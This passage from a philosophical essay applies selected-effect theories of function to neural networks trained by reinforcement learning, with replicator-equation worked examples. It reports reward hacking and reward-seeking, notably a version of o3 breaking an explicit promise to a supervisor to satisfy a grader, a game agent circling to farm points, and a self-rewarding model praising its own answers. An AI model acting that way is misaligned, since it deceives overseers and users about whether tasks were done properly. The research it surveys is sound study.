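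*Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) quotes a theory that applies the same idea to what happens before an answer appears. The theory defines a cognitive pattern as a computation inside an AI that influences its actions. For example, a robot might have a pattern that makes it grab whatever its trash detector picks out. According to the theory, such patterns gain or lose influence by selection, depending on the rewards the resulting actions bring.

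A sceptic can still object that a probability is a fact about one network, and that a likelier answer has not left any copies. But the network goes on to produce more answers of that kind because earlier ones scored well. A person's habits spread through that person's behaviour in the same way, and Millikan was willing to attribute functions to customs.

### The replicator equation

For one form of reinforcement learning, the resemblance to selection is exact. Suppose that a type makes up a share p of a population, that it reproduces at a rate r, and that r̄ is the population's average rate. The standard equation for how the share changes is

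dp/dt = p(r − r̄)

Evolutionary theorists call this the replicator equation. A type spreads if it does better than average, and it spreads faster the more common it already is.

Now let p be the probability that a network produces some behaviour, and r the reward for it. In the simplest case, the network has one adjustable number z for each behaviour, and a behaviour's probability is its eᶻ divided by the sum of eᶻ over all behaviours. The natural policy gradient algorithm raises the average reward r̄ by the steepest route, measuring the length of a step by how much the probabilities change. In this case it changes each z at the rate r − r̄. The proportional growth rate of p is the growth rate of its own z minus the probability-weighted average growth rate of all the z's. That average is zero because rewards above and below r̄ cancel out, so the proportional growth rate of p is r − r̄, which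 is the replicator equation.

Suppose there are two behaviours, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0, and the rewarded one starts at p = 0.1. The average reward is then 0.1, and p rises at a rate of 0.1 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.09. The other behaviour falls at the same rate. From then on, the odds of the rewarded behaviour multiply by e, about 2.72, in each unit of time:

| Time | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
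|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.94 |

A beneficial mutation spreads through a large population along the same S-shaped curve.

The ordinary gradient instead changes each z at the rate p(r − r̄), because a network that rarely produces a behaviour gets little information about it. In the example, p then changes at 2p²(1 − p)², which is only 0.0162 at the start. The two methods use different time units, but we can still compare how much rarity slows each one. Starting from 0.01 instead of 0.1 roughly doubles the time p takes to reach one half under the natural gradient, and multiplies it by about eight under the ordinary one.

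Under the ordinary gradient, a behaviour can become less likely even when its reward is above average. Take three behaviours with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0 and probabilities of 0.60, 0.01 and 0.39. The average reward is 0.609, so the rare behaviour should spread under the replicator equation. The ordinary gradient at first makes it rarer, because the common behaviour with the top reward grows so quickly. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* explores "rich-get-richer" dynamics and how much a network's starting point affects the result of training.

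Real networks are more complicated because their behaviours share weights, so a change that strengthens one may strengthen or weaken others. The main idea still seems to hold. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), an analysis of training on tasks with checkable answers, derives a rule under which answers become more likely if their "evolution advantage" exceeds a threshold.

Predicting the next word is less like selection. If a word comes next with frequency q in the training text, the natural gradient gives

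dp/dt = q − p

Suppose "mat" follows some phrase 60 per cent of the time and the network gives it a probability of 0.1. Training on the text raises that probability, at an initial rate of 0.5, until it reaches 0.6. Reinforcement learning would have pushed the best-rewarded word towards 1. The replicator equation can describe training on text if each word's fitness is q/p, where q is how often the word follows the phrase and p is the probability the network gives it. Fitness then falls as the word becomes more probable. But this description obscures the important difference, which is that the text supplies the right word whether or not the network would ever have produced it, while reinforcement learning can't reward a behaviour that the network never tries.

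For the network's outputs, pretraining therefore looks more like instruction than selection. The case for functions is somewhat better for the network's internal connections, since nobody supplies the right ones. These connections have their present weights because of what they contributed to earlier predictions.

### Traits that spread without being rewarded

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive another equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, for networks in training. They treat every possible pairing of a prompt and an answer as a member of a population. Let s measure how much of some trait a pair has, and let ω be the pair's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. If s can't change for a given pair, then

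change in the average trait = Cov(ω, s)

where Cov, the covariance, is positive when the pairs that gained probability tend to be those with more of the trait. The replicator equation is a special case. If s is 1 for the rewarded behaviour in the example above and 0 for the other, a small step under the natural gradient gives p(r − r̄) again, multiplied by the size of the step.

The derivation does not prove that training is selection, because reward plays no part in it. The equation would hold equally well if an engineer changed the weights by hand or a hardware fault did. It shows that a trait spread along with certain answers, but a trait has a function only if it spread *because* of something it did.

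Soubki and colleagues simulated a simple learner with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. A hidden quality determined the rewards, and some answers also had a trait that was correlated with quality but had no effect on the reward. Training made the trait more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative, which they call hitchhiking. Like the colour of the balls in Sober's toy, the trait has no function, even when training makes it more common.

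They then trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint, and the hints were right between 10 and 90 per cent of the time, depending on the run. They rewarded the model only for correct answers. The equation closely tracked changes in how much wrong hints influenced the model's answers.

Soubki and colleagues count following hints as a possible hitchhiker, because the reward doesn't target it. But training can select for a trait that the people who wrote the reward never thought of. When 90 per cent of hints are right, following them usually gives the right answer. If a model comes to follow hints for that reason, then on the selected-effect account the habit has the function of getting answers right, and it fails at that function whenever the hint is wrong.

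In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues present Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying the different pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. They confirmed it empirically across several training set-ups.

A toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more varied training favours reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader rewards and then doing that. The model divides a network's attempts at a task into those that reason about the reward and those that don't. Each approach has its own level of skill, which improves with use, and learning in one environment can carry over to others. A trick for winning one game gets stronger only when that game or a similar one comes up, whereas reasoning about the grader can get stronger in every environment. In simulations, reward-seeking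 could start out much rarer and still become dominant if the training was varied enough. This result assumes that reward-seeking brings an advantage in skill on average and carries over at least as well as the environment-specific tricks do. The post describes several of the model's other assumptions as unrealistic.

### Serving the user and pleasing the grader

When a grader rewards exactly what users want, a model that serves users and a model that pleases graders behave the same way. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell them apart. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards completing the task by whatever means necessary and a company leadership that prefers honesty. The other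 copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies were then given a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

The researchers applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. The late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9 per cent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. On coding tasks where the preferences concerned only style, such as single or double quotation marks, the models also chose the grader's preference more often as training went on.

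To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three other models to please the grader, the users or the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which party each model favoured. But reward-seeking doesn't seem to be an inevitable result of reinforcement learning. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an openly documented model, and did not find the effect.

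During training, completing tasks properly and satisfying the grader mostly went together, so the training history alone may not settle which of the two a model's behaviour is for. Avida's code for EQU has the same indeterminacy. Training reinforced all of the model's successful behaviour because the grader scored it highly, so "earning reward" is a poor description of what any particular part does, as "gaining processor time" is in Avida.

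"Pleasing the grader" becomes a better description when a network has machinery that estimates what the grader will reward and adjusts the answer to fit. That machinery has its own job, which it could do badly by estimating wrongly. Højmark and colleagues' results suggest that the late version of o3 has something of this kind. The increase over the training run is some evidence that training favoured it, though it could have increased as a by-product of a more general improvement in reasoning. To show that its function is to please the grader, a researcher would need to find the machinery and show that it spread because its estimates raised the score.

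### Can training give a network's states meaning?

Many philosophers use an inner state's function to explain what it represents, as with the frog's signal for food. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) apply this approach to language models. Their title adapts Harnad's question of how the symbols in a computer could mean anything without a person to interpret them. They distinguish five meanings of "grounding" and argue that the central one is referential grounding, the connection between an internal state and the thing in the world it is about.

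On their view, a state must carry information about something and must also have acquired, through selection or learning, the function of carrying that information. People who rate answers care whether the answers are true, so RLHF can preserve a network's states because they track facts about the world, even though pretraining might seem to give them only the function of predicting text.

Suppose a network has a state that leads it to name Paris as the capital of France, and France then moves its capital to Lyon. The state would still predict the next word in old books very well, but if its function is to get the capital right, it would now be failing. A history of training that rewarded true answers would make this a failure of the state itself, and not just a disappointment to the user.

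Raters reward answers they believe are true, so a critic could object that the state's function is to produce answers that raters will accept. This makes little difference when the question is about the capital of France, because raters know the answer and their approval depends on the fact. But if they can't follow a long proof, their approval may depend mostly on whether it looks right. So RLHF probably gives a network functions concerning the world in some areas, and functions concerning only its raters in others.

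*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises a different objection. Coelho Mollo and Millière take no position on whether language models understand anything, so it is unclear what grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. The paper also notes that they accept that some models can achieve grounding in limited domains without RLHF, which makes the role of human feedback less clear. The second point seems fair. As for the first, a state can be about something without anybody understanding it. Grounding would add the possibility of being wrong, which is roughly what a function adds to any trait.

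Other critics would reject the argument at its first step. Millikan's copying requirement, which Roloff defends, would exclude the connections in a network that has only been trained, because they change strength but don't reproduce. This seems to be the most serious objection to selected-effect functions in networks, and someone who rejects Garson's extension to synapses should probably accept it. The network's parts could still have derived functions. If engineers built a training procedure to produce useful networks, the parts could derive their functions from that procedure, as a can opener's parts do from its designers.

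### Copies and criteria

Successful networks do eventually get copied. A company that releases a model copies its weights onto many machines, and keeps doing so because the model does things people will pay for. It withdraws models that do them less well. This is reproduction through other agents, like that of the seedless watermelon, and on Kingma's view it should be enough for selected-effect functions. But the company copies all the weights, including any that contribute nothing, so the copying doesn't help much to determine what a particular part is for.

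The copies are also identical, so selection has no differences among them to act on. Variation arises when companies try different ways of training a new model. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) represents rival training recipes as a population in which fitter recipes have more successors. It works out what happens when selection favours recipes whose later stages of training impose new demands on the network more strongly. The comparison with descent is reasonable because companies keep recipes that worked and modify them, but selection among recipes would be very close to what breeders do.

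People set the criterion for success in training. A language model's answers succeed because a grader that people built approves of them. Popa's argument about makers' goals therefore applies better to trained networks than to Tierra's parasites. When a model solves equations because its trainers rewarded correct solutions, the function of solving them comes largely from the trainers' goals, much as the function of a Holstein's milk comes from the goals of the cow's breeders.

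Reward-seeking is less clearly borrowed. OpenAI chose the graders, but presumably to get models to do the tasks, and its leadership would hardly choose a model that breaks promises to satisfy a grader. The barnyard grass that came to look like rice is a similar case. If pleasing the grader is a function of some part of o3, there is a fair case that the function is original, at least where it conflicts with what the grader was for.

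In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) gave up even more control. A small language model rated each of its own answers from 0 to 9, with no criteria, and training used the rating as the reward. Zhong ran this 60 times from the same starting model, with the same prompts in the same order. By the end, the model declared love for the universe in some runs, declared party loyalty in one, and produced strings of hyphenated words in others.

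Nobody chose these results. But the runs began alike and ended very differently, so chance presumably strongly influenced which habits took hold, and a habit that spreads by luck has no selected-effect function. A better candidate comes from a run in which the model began announcing that its answer was complete and deserved "a full Band 10/10". If such sentences spread because they raised the rating, then raising the rating is their function. Zhong set up the loop without favouring that effect, but the model's idea of a good answer came from earlier training that people had designed, so even here the criterion isn't wholly independent of human design.

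### Functions without wants

A heart has the function of pumping blood without wanting to pump it. The call instruction in a Tierran parasite likewise has a function without wanting anything. This is easier to forget with neural networks, because their behaviour often looks purposeful and they can write about their aims.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a network that learned to play a boat-racing game. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, not for finishing. The boat ended up circling in a lagoon, where it could hit the same few targets each time they reappeared. On the selected-effect account, the circling has the function of scoring points, because scoring points is why it persisted. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, uses the boat to distinguish earning a high reward in a way the designers didn't intend from seeking reward.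 People often confuse the two, but the boat did only the first, because it had no concept of reward.

The philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that something can have goals without being a person, but that having a function, as a heart does, is not enough. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), he argues that networks trained by reinforcement learning can be agents, whereas those trained only to match correct outputs are not. A network that labels X-rays gets the same next image however it labelled the last one, but a move in a game changes what the player faces next. Reinforcement learning favours moves that lead to good results later. By this standard, the boat has a minimal goal, and a language model that has only been pretrained does not.

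Wanting something usually also involves acting differently as one's beliefs change, even though the want stays the same. A person who wants to catch a train walks faster if they learn it will leave early, and takes a different road if they learn the usual one is closed. Højmark and colleagues test for this pattern by changing a model's beliefs about the grader and measuring whether its behaviour changes to match. The late version of o3 showed the pattern strongly in the promise-breaking task. Philosophers who define desires by their effects on action might call that a simple desire for the grader's approval. Those who think desire involves feeling would need a very different kind of evidence.

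Even where a trained system wants something, its functions don't show what it wants. Our taste for sugar presumably evolved because sugar provides energy, but people with a sweet tooth want cake, and many would prefer it without the calories. Training leaves a similar gap between function and motivation. *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) describes rewarding a behaviour as strengthening both a skill and the motivation behind it. If several motivations would lead to the same answer, rewarding that answer can strengthen whichever one produced it. A model might give honest answers because it has learned to value honesty or because it expects a grader to check.

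We also can't find out simply by asking the models. In Zhong's experiment, the original model always denied having feelings, but many versions trained on their own ratings claimed to have them, and a few claimed to be suffering. Zhong found that many of these versions tended to answer "Yes" to any question.
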